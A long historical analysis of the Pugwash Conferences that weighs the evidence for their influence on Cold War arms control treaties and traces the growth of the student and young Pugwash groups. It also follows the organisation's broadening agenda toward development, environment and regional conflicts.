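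Treaties could have weakened Pugwash in ways that would not appear in any count. Once officials were meeting regularly to negotiate, a presidential adviser had less reason to spend a week at a private conference, and governments had less need of what he heard there. The 1978 complaints about weak papers and the difficulty of finding good participants are consistent with this, but an overcrowded calendar would explain them just as well. Records of who attended in the 1970s, and how close they were to their governments, could help settle this, but historians have so far concentrated on Pugwash's first decade.

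The end of the Cold War tested Pugwash more than any treaty had, because it removed the division Pugwash existed to bridge. Pugwash still held seven meetings in 1992 and eight in 1993.

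## How much did Pugwash influence governments?

Pugwash could have held all these meetings without any government taking notice. Its leaders relied on the Track II route, in which participants who changed their minds in private would take the new ideas to officials at home. Ruth Adams, who helped organise the first conference and took part for decades, told Spencer (1996, *The impact of Pugwash*) that Pugwash always tried to work through the official negotiators. In 1995 Pugwash's London office claimed that insights from Pugwash discussions "tend to penetrate quickly to the appropriate levels of official ...", because so many participants advised governments or had held office.

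To show that this happened in a particular case, a historian has to establish that participants changed their minds when they otherwise would not have, that they then told someone in power, and that this person acted differently as a result. For Pugwash, the evidence is usually strongest for the change of mind and weakest for the effect on what those in power did.

### The switchboard and the strong state

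Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and bring those beliefs into policy. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in 1992. Kraft and Sachse report that he described Pugwash as a kind of "switchboard" through which experts in different countries made and maintained connections. They like the image because it covers Pugwash's role as a broker between allies as well as enemies.

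American scientists had worked out their argument about missile defence before they took it to Pugwash, so in this case Pugwash connected people but did not supply the ideas. Other scholars credit Pugwash with more, including the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who thought that its meetings also generated new ideas, especially for the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An idea's effect in a country depended on how that country made decisions. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that people who promoted disarmament across borders had considerable success in influencing Soviet security policy in the 1980s. When the Soviet system opened up after 1989, they could promote their policies more freely but were less able to get them carried out.

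A few men decided Soviet security policy. A Soviet physicist could not campaign against a weapon or lobby a parliament, and he needed permission even to attend a conference. But a senior physicist knew some of the men who made policy, and few people outside that group could block its decisions. An American physicist could say almost anything to almost anyone, but so could supporters of the weapons he opposed.

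Pugwash's influence is easier to find in Moscow than in Washington, which is consistent with this explanation. The US government also influenced American participants. They at times kept in close touch with the White House so that foreign colleagues would take them seriously, according to Evangelista and colleagues. In the early 1960s, the State Department also barred advisers to the government's arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

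### Why would anyone ban a shield?

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down incoming missiles. American scientists had two reasons to object to these weapons, even though they were meant to protect people.

The first was that a shield would speed up the arms race, because the other side's cheapest response would be to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it.

The second was that defences would make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a shield that can stop 200. If one side waits and the other fires everything, 800 warheads get through. But if the first side strikes before then and destroys 800 of the other's warheads on the ground, its shield can stop the remaining 200. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, and would know that the other did too.

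This argument depends on the idea that both sides are safer when each can retaliate, which was unfamiliar to many Soviet participants. The Soviet military still planned to strike first if it believed an American attack was coming.

### From 1964 to the treaty

Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* traces the argument from the conferences to the Soviet leadership, relying largely on Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of what the Americans told him, but he was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who knew him before and after these meetings thought they had changed his mind. Sources differ about his views, but this is the most specific evidence that any Soviet participant changed position.

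The conferences alone would probably not have been enough, because the Americans needed to return to the argument several times with the same people, and that was hard to do at a conference with dozens of participants and a crowded agenda. The Doty group was much better suited to it. According to Kubbig (1998), in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, the idea of a separate US-Soviet study group first came up at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Pugwash deserves some credit for what the group did, because in 1957 American and Soviet scientists did not yet know each other and had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons.

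By 1967 the Soviet participants were disagreeing in front of foreigners. At a conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist supported limits on missile defences and a Soviet military official opposed them. Political leaders in Moscow learned of the dispute, and that December Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Doty group.

The two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 and signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. The treaty let each side defend two sites, its capital and one field of long-range missiles. The governments reduced this to one site each in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

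### Did the scientists persuade Moscow?

Kubbig argues that the Americans radically changed the Soviet leadership's position, and that Pugwash and the Doty group did much to lay the intellectual and political foundations of the treaty. He bases this on sources that nobody had systematically evaluated before. Like other research of the mid-1990s, his work also draws partly on interviews with participants, as Evangelista notes in his commentary in Kraft and Sachse's volume. Such sources are good evidence of who met whom and what they argued about, but they are much less reliable on why the Soviet leaders made their decision, because most participants were not present for it.

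Rotblat said two physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, had shaped Soviet policy. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* also credits them with helping to persuade their government. Both were senior enough for this to be plausible. Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional ties to the small group that decided the matter, which included the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister and a commission on arms control. But Rani found very little evidence that any scientist appealed to these leaders directly. Because the Soviet government was so secretive, such conversations may have taken place without leaving a record.

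Several other things could explain the Soviet decision:

- American officials made the same argument before and during the talks, so the leaders would have heard it anyway.
- Brezhnev and his prime minister badly wanted an arms control agreement of some kind.
- Their technical advisers may have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case the Soviet Union gave up very little.
- Some Soviet citizens who never went to Pugwash came to oppose missile defences by reading American writing and thinking about it, although Evangelista considers them unusually independent.

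Soviet officials endorsed the American reasoning in public and in private, but they may simply have been showing that they were ready to negotiate.

Evangelista does not think any of the rival explanations was decisive. Rani is less sure, and considers it about equally likely that the leaders had already given up on the technology and would have agreed to limits whatever the scientists told them. She told a reader that she did not think Pugwash was necessary for the treaty, and that if it had any effect, it was to make the Soviet side propose extensive limits and want an agreement.

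That seems about right. The Americans very probably persuaded some well-placed Soviet scientists, who would have had trouble hearing a sympathetic version of the argument anywhere else. Those scientists probably gave their leaders another reason to do what they were already inclined to do. This is less than Kubbig claims, but few private groups can plausibly claim even that much influence on a superpower's defence policy.

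The treaty may have mattered less than many people think. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a full national defence. Rani thinks the main benefit was better relations between the superpowers, which made later agreements easier to reach. She doubts that Pugwash much influenced the limits on offensive missiles that the two countries agreed at the same time.

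### Moscow and the sealed boxes

Kraft calls the 1960 Moscow conference a breakthrough in East-West dialogue. Its clearest result was the proposal for what became the Doty group. This influence was indirect. The conference improved contacts between scientists, but historians have not identified any policy that it changed.

Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, makes a more ambitious claim about the test ban. He writes that a 1962 Pugwash meeting and the discussions after it influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty. According to Street, American and Soviet scientists at the meeting developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed stations with instruments that would record tremors in the ground. The boxes were meant to help because an underground nuclear test can look like a small earthquake, and the Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors travelling around its territory to check. Street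 dates the treaty to October 1963, which is when it took effect. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed it that August.

A bigger problem is that the treaty did not cover underground tests, so the boxes meant to detect them were not needed. The proposal may still have helped by giving both sides something to discuss, but that is hard to show.

Rubinson, who has written a study of scientists and the test ban, also reviewed the literature on Pugwash's influence. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, a summary by the project's philanthropic funder, found his review fairly convincing. The funder noted that people closely involved in the negotiations on both the test ban and missile defence had credited Pugwash directly, but acknowledged that it had not examined a highly detailed case. Rubinson's own research on the American group is a reason for caution, because it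 shows how much suspicion Pugwash faced in Washington in the years around the treaty.

Evangelista's book traces in detail how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's approach to a test ban developed. Physics Today's *Unarmed Forces*, a review of the book, finds the argument powerful but notes that officials in both countries instinctively dismissed the scientists as "amateurs". However, the book covers many kinds of activist, including doctors, women's organisations and religious groups, so evidence that they collectively influenced Khrushchev does not show that Pugwash did.

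Pugwash also had at least one rival as an unofficial channel. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy* (Pietrobon, 2016) examines the part that Cousins, an American magazine editor, played in the 1963 breakthrough. If several private go-betweens were involved, a negotiator who remembers Pugwash fondly may be giving it too much credit.

### Messages to Hanoi

The Vietnam channel of 1967 worked differently, because its purpose was to carry messages between governments at war. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Dialogue Across Divides*, trace it to a June meeting in Paris between three French scientists, three Americans, two Soviets and Rotblat. The group devised a formula for stopping the escalation. Marcovich and Aubrac took it up with Hanoi, while Kissinger kept Washington informed. The American government code-named the contacts PENNSYLVANIA.

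There is little doubt that this attempt reached both governments, which makes it unlike most of the other cases. It is less clear whether it achieved anything. It failed at the time, but Robert McNamara, then the US Secretary of Defense, later credited it with laying the groundwork for the terms that led to negotiations in Paris. McNamara was in a good position to know, but he was also defending a peace effort he had been part of, and he later became a frequent participant in Pugwash.

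### Chemical and biological weapons

Pugwash had more direct access to governments on chemical weapons, because some of the official negotiators came to its workshops. Street credits the workshops with bringing the negotiators together with technical, academic and industrial experts, and with helping to lay the framework for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans these weapons. He singles out the work of Julian Perry Robinson, a member of British Pugwash. Pugwash first discussed chemical weapons in 1959, long before its regular workshops on them began.

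Street also says that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 resulted from close cooperation between Pugwash, the World Health Organization and Solly Zuckerman, who chaired a committee appointed by the United Nations. The cooperation is easy to believe, since Kaplan worked at the World Health Organization. Saying that the treaty resulted from it is a much stronger claim, and Street gives no evidence about how the governments decided.

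Pugwash's work on chemical weapons has attracted far less attention than its work on missile defence, but it may have been the group's most useful. A ban on chemical weapons requires rules about which substances to cover and how to inspect factories. Experts who meet for years can help negotiators with such questions even if they never change a leader's mind.

The cases compare roughly as follows:

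| Case | Evidence that it reached officials | Evidence that it changed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, 1964 to 1972 | Moderate | Moderate, but disputed |
| Chemical weapons | Strong | Moderate, mostly from participants |
| Vietnam channel, 1967 | Strong | Weak |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Weak |
| Sealed seismic stations, 1962 | Moderate | Weak |
| Moscow conference, 1960 | Weak | None |

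Missile defence may score well partly because scholars have studied it most. A doctoral student of arms control who read Rani's work worried that she had picked the case because it was a success. Rani replied that she wanted to know how much such talks can achieve at their best. That is a reasonable aim, but it means missile defence should not be taken as typical of what Pugwash did.

### Missing records

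Evangelista used the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee, which few Western scholars of Pugwash had done. One of his most valuable finds was a September 1972 report on Pugwash's achievements over fifteen years by Millionshchikov, then head of the Soviet group. The report gives some idea of how Soviet participants judged their own influence. But Millionshchikov was writing four months after the ABM Treaty to persuade the Academy to keep supporting Pugwash, so he had a strong reason to emphasize its achievements. Evangelista says that a few documents and several interviews do not amount to a history of Pugwash.

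The evidence also has gaps outside Moscow. Kraft studied scientists from East and West Germany who worked together through Pugwash in the early 1960s, but could not determine how far they reached or influenced leaders in either capital.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that research on the end of the Cold War contains dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy, including Evangelista's, but only a few basic accounts of the country's economic and other material constraints. A historian who looks only for persuasion will tend to find it, even where a government changed course mainly because it was running out of money.

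### Was Moscow using Pugwash?

Western critics said that Pugwash spread Soviet propaganda, while Soviet hardliners said that it served Western imperialism. The Western critics were right about Moscow's aims, since in the early years the Soviet government hoped to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy. It chose the Soviet participants, kept them under surveillance and tried, with mixed success, to dictate what they said. The historian Fabian Lüscher, whose work Rani draws on, describes Soviet scientists performing a balancing act. They could lose their place at the conferences if they contradicted their government too loudly, but Western scientists would have no reason to trust them if they only repeated its positions.

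The charge affected how people in Pugwash behaved. Its leaders were wary of the word "peace", which many in the West regarded as a Soviet slogan. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped organise the first conference, stepped back because he feared his politics would harm its reputation. Adams recalled that anyone in the West who used the phrase "general and complete disarmament" was taken for a communist tool, so Szilard avoided it.

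Rotblat in effect replied to this in his interview with Spencer. He described Pugwash as largely a process of educating the Soviet and American scientists, and cited missile defence as a case where one could see the education working. His answer is reasonable on missile defence, where Soviet scientists took up an American argument that their own military opposed, which would be surprising if Pugwash were a Soviet front organisation. It is weaker on Germany and Vietnam, where Soviet participants mostly kept to their government's line.

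Moscow's surveillance may even have helped the Americans, because a Soviet government that watched Pugwash for propaganda purposes also had to read reports of what the Americans said there. Evangelista thinks that one Soviet participant, a KGB agent, could have reported directly to the top leadership. The critics saw such men as proof that Pugwash was compromised, but these men were also among the people best placed to carry an argument to the Kremlin.

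A different criticism came from inside Pugwash. To persuade governments, the Americans and Soviets took nuclear deterrence as their starting point. This meant asking for less than Pugwash's founders wanted, which may have gained Pugwash some of its influence. Japanese participants, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, objected to this approach in the 1960s. Adams later said that arms control had made the weapons more acceptable.

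### Did influence fade as other channels opened?

Pugwash plausibly mattered most when the two sides had few other ways to talk. Gottstein and Matz (2007) write in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* that better relations and a wider range of unofficial channels made Pugwash somewhat less visible, but also provided other ways to reach similar ends.

The literature review suggests that Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy may have peaked in the 1980s, even though American and Soviet officials had by then been negotiating for over a decade. Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Two of Gorbachev's advisers, Georgi Arbatov and Evgeny Velikhov, had attended Pugwash conferences. Rotblat also believed, after talking to Arbatov and others, that Pugwash had influenced Yuri Andropov, who led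 the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984 and was Gorbachev's patron.

These are impressive witnesses, but they were speaking well after the event, to or about a man they admired. Velikhov ran his own committee against nuclear war, and the physicians' federation also had access to Gorbachev, so it is hard to say how much Pugwash in particular influenced him. Still, Gorbachev listened to scientists in the 1980s even though he had plenty of other people to listen to, which suggests that a receptive leader mattered more than a shortage of other channels.

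Pugwash lost that advantage when the Soviet system changed. After 1989 its Russian participants could speak freely, but persuading one or two powerful men was no longer enough to set policy. By Evangelista's reasoning, this change probably reduced Pugwash's influence more than competition from other channels did.

Later influence is also harder to detect. An official who hears the same idea from an institute, a rival dialogue and a former colleague may not know which of them influenced a decision. Gottstein and Matz accept that Pugwash helped prepare the Cold War treaties, but find it "hard to say" how far its more recent meetings affected government decisions. Even Christiansen and Simonen, who are sympathetic to Pugwash, describe its impact on world politics as modest.

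## Did student and young Pugwash groups renew the network?

Pugwash relied on its participants' standing and contacts to reach governments, and by the 1980s many of those participants were old. The founders, mostly physicists of one generation, had invited people they already knew. Rotblat, the youngest signatory of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, was 48 at the first conference. At the thirtieth-anniversary conference in 1987 he was 78, and the Federation of American Scientists still considered him Pugwash's guiding spirit. The retiring head of the Soviet group was 80. One speaker at the conference complained about how much time Pugwash spent reading death notices.

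Barnaby predicted that year that Pugwash would die if it failed to attract young scientists. In principle, it could have kept replacing 70-year-olds with 50-year-olds, since most people at its meetings were first-timers and government advisers tend to be middle-aged. But it would have lost some continuity, because someone who first attends at 50 has fewer years to build up contacts. Through student groups, people from rival countries could meet in their twenties and still know each other when some of them had influence.

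### Letting students in

The first young people at Pugwash conferences came with their parents. International Student/Young Pugwash's *History of ISYP* dates formal participation to 1970, when Pugwash invited a small group of students to its twentieth conference, in the United States. Students then attended the annual conferences regularly. Getting Pugwash to let them form their own groups was harder, because senior participants doubted that such groups were desirable or feasible and worried about how the groups would be tied to Pugwash. Kaplan, as head of Pugwash, did much to persuade them.

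In 1979 Jeffrey Leifer and fellow students at the University of California, San Diego, founded the group that became Student Pugwash USA. Canadian students started their own group the same year. The American group's first conference lasted a week that June, and the advertised speakers included Feld, the polio vaccine pioneer Jonas Salk and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. Two federal agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, paid for the conference with a $90,000 grant, according to UC San Diego's *Applicants being sought for Pugwash conference* (1979). Even adjusted for inflation, that was more than the American Pugwash group had usually raised in a year in the 1960s. Educating students was probably easier to fund than private talks with Soviet scientists.

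Any student at an American university could apply to the U.S. Student Pugwash Conference, whereas Pugwash itself still invited its participants. The organisers picked 75 students from several hundred applicants, according to UC San Diego's notice to editors, *Invitation to attend U.S. Student Pugwash Conference* (May 1979). Open applications gave Pugwash a way to find people nobody inside it knew.

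### The American group at its height

Students from the 1983 conference started chapters on their home campuses. There were about 15 chapters by 1987, and the group held an international conference roughly every two years.

The 1994 conference, at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, shows how far Student Pugwash USA had grown. The group's *Science and Technology for the 21st Century* reports that staff mailed more than 14,300 posters and application packets. Over 300 students sent in a preliminary form, and 171 completed the full application, which required a paper on one of six topics. Two experts on each topic read the applications, and 91 students from 25 countries attended. Women made up 48% of them, a far higher share than at any early Pugwash meeting. Each morning the students met in working groups of about fifteen, with six to ten experts in each group. Students and experts ate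 and slept in the same buildings.

Fourteen organisations supported the conference, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Ploughshares Fund, two arms of the drug company Ciba-Geigy, two local banks and the US Department of Energy. Student Pugwash USA reported that its chapter programme now covered over 200 campuses and engaged thousands of students a year. It was writing partly for its funders, and some of those campuses may not have had active chapters, but the programme had clearly grown a great deal since 1987.

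### No positions, and almost every subject

Student Pugwash USA takes no position on policy. "We don't tell students what to think or what's ethical", it says. It aims to give students a way of thinking through ethical questions in their work, and members who want to campaign can do so elsewhere. This openness has limits. In the 1980s the group held debates on whether human activity was changing the climate, but it now regards that question as settled and debates what to do about climate change, according to its *Introduction to Student Pugwash and the Rotblat Society* (2020).

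Neutrality also made it easier to get funding from the Department of Energy, which is responsible for building American nuclear weapons and would have been unlikely to pay for students to campaign against them.

The subjects were wide-ranging from the start. The 1979 workshops covered biomedical research, defence policy, developing countries, human values and scientists in politics. By 1994 only one of the six working groups dealt with war and peace; the others were on the environment, genetics, health care, communications and design. Of the students, 28% came from the sciences and 41% from the social sciences.

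This breadth attracted students and donors, such as Ciba-Geigy, who might have ignored a group concerned only with nuclear weapons. But it later made fundraising harder, according to Sharlissa Moore, the group's president in the early 2010s. She wrote in CSPO's *Student Pugwash*, published by a science policy centre at Arizona State University, that funders often focus on a single issue. By then the group had no paid staff and little money. It had also begun to offer online projects and one-off events, because students were too busy to run chapters.

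The group's breadth also made it less useful to Pugwash as a source of recruits. If the working groups were roughly equal in size, only about fifteen students at the 1994 conference spent their mornings on security. Students who had attended one international conference could not apply to another. This rule was fair to other applicants, but the founders of Pugwash had come to trust one another by meeting year after year.

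### An international body

National student groups existed in ten countries by 1987, and they held their first joint conference in the Netherlands in 1988. From 1997 they usually met just before the annual Pugwash conference, which made it easier for students and senior participants to mix.

In 1999 Student Pugwash USA held a reunion in San Diego for its twentieth anniversary. Moden (1999), in *Student Pugwash USA 20th Anniversary Conference*, reported that participants discussed setting up an international office, which Rotblat strongly supported. At a meeting in South Africa that year, student groups endorsed the idea of an international organisation. The Norwegian government and Pugwash paid for a coordinator for six months, and International Student/Young Pugwash (ISYP) formally began in September 2001.

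Under its first statutes, ISYP was more democratic than Pugwash. The national groups formed a general assembly, which elected the board, and the Pugwash Council had one non-voting representative. Rotblat filled that seat until 2004, when he was 95. The statutes also provided for a secretariat once there was enough money, but ISYP had not set one up by 2005.

Most of the available figures on the groups' size come from the groups themselves. International Student/Young Pugwash (2014) reported on its conference in Istanbul. Weiss, Pirnavskaia and Suh (2023) described the organisation they were then running in *Report to Pugwash Council*. International Student/Young Pugwash's *National & Local Chapters* gives the latest list of groups.

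| Year | Size |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 75 students at the first American conference |
| 1987 | About 15 American chapters, involving 30 universities; groups in ten countries |
| 1994 | 91 students at the American conference; chapter programme on over 200 campuses; groups in 18 other countries |
| 1999 | 202 people from 31 countries at the American reunion, including alumni and senior experts |
| 2013 | 25 people from 18 countries at the ISYP conference in Istanbul |
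| 2023 | 17 people running ISYP; 400 newsletter subscribers |
| 2026 | About 13 national or local groups |

These figures measure different things, and the American conferences had staff and foundation grants that ISYP lacked. Still, the student movement was almost certainly larger in the 1990s than it is now. Students have at some point formed groups in more than 30 countries, and well over half of those countries no longer seem to have one, although the current list may be missing a few.

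Student organisations are hard to keep going because their members graduate. By 2005, International Student/Young Pugwash (ISYP) had replaced its electronic newsletter with an online journal. According to The Trebuchet's *Nuclear Concerns & Disarmament*, the founding director of the Institute for Global Leadership, a student programme at Tufts University, began a six-year effort in 2016 to help revitalise the network. In 2021 almost the whole leadership changed at once. This could easily have ended ISYP, but it survived because the outgoing board had spent much of the previous year recruiting its successors.

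### How many of them stayed?

The best evidence that student groups renewed Pugwash is one statement on its website that five members of its current Council first became involved through ISYP. If the Council still has about 28 members, as it did in the early 2000s, that is a little under a fifth. This is a substantial share for a network with so little money, though it doesn't show whether the five would have joined Pugwash anyway.

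The remaining evidence is mainly individual careers. Sandra Ionno Butcher was executive director of Student Pugwash USA in 1999 and later became executive director of Pugwash itself and a Council member, according to FCNL's speakers' list, *International Student/Young Pugwash and Student Young Pugwash-UK*. She moved between the two organisations, but she may have entered the student group as an employee rather than a student.

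The American group tried to measure its effect. At the end of the 1994 conference, 73% of the students returned a questionnaire, and 82% said the week had helped them make decisions about their studies or careers. But they had just spent an enjoyable week together, which may have influenced their answers, and the decisions could have been about unrelated fields such as genetics. In 1999 the group began a more serious evaluation of its first twenty years, with a follow-up planned a year after the reunion, but it seems not to have published the results. Moden wrote that many alumni had reached leading positions in universities, business and government. The one alumnus she named among the main speakers, Hal Harvey, ran a foundation that worked on energy.

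Nobody appears to have counted how many student members later joined a national Pugwash group or made a career in arms control. There are also no published figures on how old people were when they first attended a Pugwash conference, so it is impossible to say whether newcomers got younger after 1979. A historian could still work out some of this by comparing the students' names in the 1994 report with the list of everyone who attended a Pugwash meeting up to 2007.

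In the meantime, the ages of Pugwash's leaders are a rough guide. Christiansen and Simonen decided to write their history after an Italian Pugwash meeting in the autumn of 2022, where they saw that the secretary-general, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, and the "old guard" were "getting noticeably old". Many were veterans of the Cold War, and much of their work was recorded only in their memories. A student who was 21 at the first San Diego conference would have been 64 by then, old enough to lead Pugwash. If the early student groups had supplied many leaders, Christiansen and Simonen would have had less reason for alarm. Christiansen was one of ISYP's advisers in 2023, so he had an interest in seeing younger people come forward, but the leaders' ages are a matter of fact.

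### Schools and summer symposia

Young scientists could also enter arms control without joining a student group. Italian physicists active in Pugwash founded the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts (ISODARCO) in 1966, well before the first student group. It runs short residential courses where specialists teach younger researchers and officials. Fellowships at university centres offered longer training.

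The International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs began in 1989 for young scientists already working on international security. It had hosted more than 500 people by 2019, or about 17 a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* (2014). The Union, an American advocacy group, credits the symposia with leading to the first independent arms control research centre in Russia, the first programme on peace research and education in Pakistan, and the first university-based arms control programme in China. The Princeton School on Science and Global Security has since taken over organising the symposia.

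The Union was describing its own programme, and people who already worked on security might have founded these centres without it. Even so, three research programmes are a more definite result than any the student groups can show in arms control, though Student Pugwash USA reached far more people, counting tens of thousands of members and audience members over the years by its own estimate. The symposium probably did better at producing specialists because it chose people who had already picked the subject and needed colleagues. But those specialists strengthened arms control in general, and Pugwash gained only if it then invited them.

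### Young Pugwash since 2022

ISYP has recently become more active, and its work now more closely resembles that of Pugwash itself. In 2022 it held a two-day conference in Berlin on nuclear weapons and new technology, followed by a writing workshop run by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It also started online discussions for students and young professionals from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal. Participants often told the organisers that the discussions were crucial for understanding "what the other side is thinking", and Soviet and American scientists had said much the same of Pugwash. International Student/Young Pugwash's *ISYP Members Actively Participate in the 2026 NPT Review Conference* reports that two ISYP members spoke at a side event during the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in New York.

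Scientists have been harder to attract. In 2023 ISYP was forming a "Hard Scientist Task Force" to work out how to involve more of them, according to Weiss and colleagues. This is an odd and fairly serious problem for the youth wing of a scientists' movement, since people listened to the founders partly because of their work in physics.

Young people still receive funding in small amounts, often through Pugwash. International Pugwash helped pay for the Berlin conference and new software. The MacArthur Foundation's *U.S. Pugwash* lists a 2025 grant of $45,000 to send young people to a conference in Japan.

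The Pugwash-Carnegie fellowship, announced in June 2026, goes further because it puts a younger person on Pugwash's staff. According to Pugwash (2026), the first fellow, Nicolas Ayala Arboleda, spent several years in ISYP's leadership and works on space and quantum technologies. He will support a project on the effects of nuclear war. Pugwash's senior scientists long worked without pay, and a staff post is open to people who could not afford to do that. One fellow makes little difference to the average age, but Karen Hallberg, the secretary-general, expects to appoint more.

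## Did a wider agenda help Pugwash last?

Pugwash could also find new people by taking up new subjects, and it began to do this long before it had student groups. By the early 2000s, about half of its meetings covered subjects other than weapons or East-West security. Some of these dealt with AIDS, biotechnology or economic inequality, and many more with regional conflicts such as the one over Kashmir.

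The figures below come from using titles to sort the meetings that Butcher and colleagues list, including the few without a number of their own.

| Period | Meetings | Development, environment, energy, health and science | Regional or ethnic conflict and intervention | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 39 | 5 | 0 | 13% |
| 1970s | 50 | 16 | 0 | 32% |
| 1980s | 72 | 2 | 5 | 10% |
| 1990s | 87 | 12 | 13 | 29% |
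| 2000 to 2007 | 81 | 14 | 26 | 49% |

Meeting titles are a rough guide to what was discussed. Several annual conferences covered development alongside disarmament, and people at a workshop on the Middle East might spend much of it on nuclear weapons. But the agenda clearly did not widen steadily. Pugwash took up development during détente and almost dropped it when fear of nuclear war returned. After the Cold War the agenda widened again, mostly to include regional conflicts.

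### Science for developing countries

Indian scientists hosted the first Pugwash conference to give much time to development, at Udaipur in January 1964. The physicist Vikram Sarabhai was the main organiser. Pugwash recorded many suggestions on science in developing nations and noted that the final session ran from 2 p.m. until 9:35 p.m.

The conference in Addis Ababa, which began on 29 December 1965, was the first mainly about development. A foundation and a university named after the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, sponsored it, and he opened it. According to Pugwash, 86 people came from 31 countries, and more than half were new to Pugwash. Four of the five working groups dealt with development and recommended training far more science teachers, giving scientists a formal role in advising cabinets, and pairing research institutes in poor countries with institutes in rich ones. The fifth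 group discussed security and could not agree on a statement about Vietnam.

The scientists connected all this to Pugwash's original purpose by arguing that poor countries would never get enough money for science and education without substantial disarmament. But in the newsletter's own report on the conference, P. J. L. called it "a matter of conjecture" whether Pugwash could add much, since so many high-level technical conferences covered the same ground. P. J. L. felt afterwards that it had, but gave no examples, and also noticed that participants from developing countries had little interest in East-West disputes, which they considered a luxury of the big powers.

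These participants did much to push Pugwash towards development, urging it to do more "on many occasions", according to a paper its American group wrote for a 1970 symposium at Stanford University. A working group at the 1969 conference in Sochi, in the Soviet Union, had asked the Americans to organise the symposium. They agreed because they thought the widening gap between rich and poor countries was as dangerous as the contest between the superpowers, and that political rivalry over aid was making it worse. Scientists from the two blocs could work together on the problem, and at Addis Ababa they had hardly argued about ideology.

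The Americans could also point to some results. At Ronneby in 1967 the chemist Carl Djerassi had proposed regional centres of excellence in research, and the first, for the study of insects, was taking shape in Nairobi. United Nations agencies were considering an international science foundation, which the oceanographer Roger Revelle had suggested in Venice in 1965. A research centre is more tangible than what Pugwash could usually show for its work on arms control, but the Americans had reason to mention successes because they were arguing for more meetings on development.

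The annual conference in Madras in January 1976 dealt mainly with development, along with resources and world security. Kaplan, who became head of Pugwash that year, came from the World Health Organization and was probably more comfortable with these subjects than a nuclear physicist would have been. In a report Pugwash printed in October, he wrote that the organization's main concern was still to stop mankind from destroying itself, but that this required "many approaches".

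By the end of 1978 the drawbacks of a wider agenda were obvious. Pugwash partly blamed the wide range of topics for the weak papers at recent conferences, and the Executive Committee, already divided over development, decided to drop any topic for which it could not find real experts. Participants from poorer countries also needed help with their fares, and in January 1977 Pugwash was asking national groups for the money.

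Larger organisations were working on the same problems. In August 1979 Kaplan addressed a United Nations conference in Vienna on science and technology for development. A few months later Pugwash published an article by M. S. Wionczek on the conference's "meagre results". Pugwash, with a few dozen scientists, was unlikely to do better than the United Nations had with all its member governments.

### The Dagomys declaration

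In the 1980s Pugwash focused on weapons again, and only two of its 72 meetings that decade were mainly about development or related subjects. Then, in September 1988, the Council met at Dagomys, a Soviet resort on the Black Sea, and called on scientists to broaden their concerns to include the destruction of the environment and the poverty of most of humanity. According to Pugwash's *Who are we?*, the Council considered it an "unusual step" to issue a separate declaration on this topic.

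In the declaration, Pugwash (1988) argued that environmental damage and mass poverty could lead to catastrophe even if the world avoided nuclear war. The Council expected rising seas, forced migration and failed harvests to cause new conflicts, so it saw the environment as a matter of security too. It called for less use of fossil fuels, an end to chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and large investments in reducing poverty. It added that none of this should reduce the commitment to disarmament.

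The Council issued the declaration collectively, so it is hard to tell who pushed for it, but it suited several groups. Scientists from poor countries could welcome its attack on an "inequitable" economic order. The Soviet hosts' leader, Gorbachev, was presenting global problems as something East and West could solve together, and the conference's title, "Global Problems and Common Security", could have come from one of his speeches. *Thirty-eighth Pugwash Conference on Science and World Affairs* (Myers, 1989) appeared in an environmental journal, so news of the conference also reached readers who had probably paid little attention to Pugwash before.

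The Council's warnings have held up well, but Pugwash did little to follow them up. Its next meeting with the environment in the title was in Lima in November 1991, more than three years later. It then held one workshop on a possible world energy organisation, in 1995, and three on the United Nations climate convention between 1996 and 1998. By then governments had their own scientific panel on climate change, with hundreds of specialists. Pugwash had nothing comparable to offer, and others were better placed to act on the warnings.

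### The loss of the original problem

The Lima meeting was part of a series on the "non-military dimensions" of security, which opened at Suraj Kund, India, in November 1989. The Berlin Wall fell that month, so Pugwash must have planned the first workshop during the Cold War. The second, in Turin, was about sharing technology between rich and poor countries. Scientists in the South had wanted such meetings for 25 years, and Pugwash could more easily make room for them once relations between the superpowers had improved. The headline of Physics Today's *Pugwash euphoria marks meeting as perestroika lowers tensions* (1989) reflects the mood by then.

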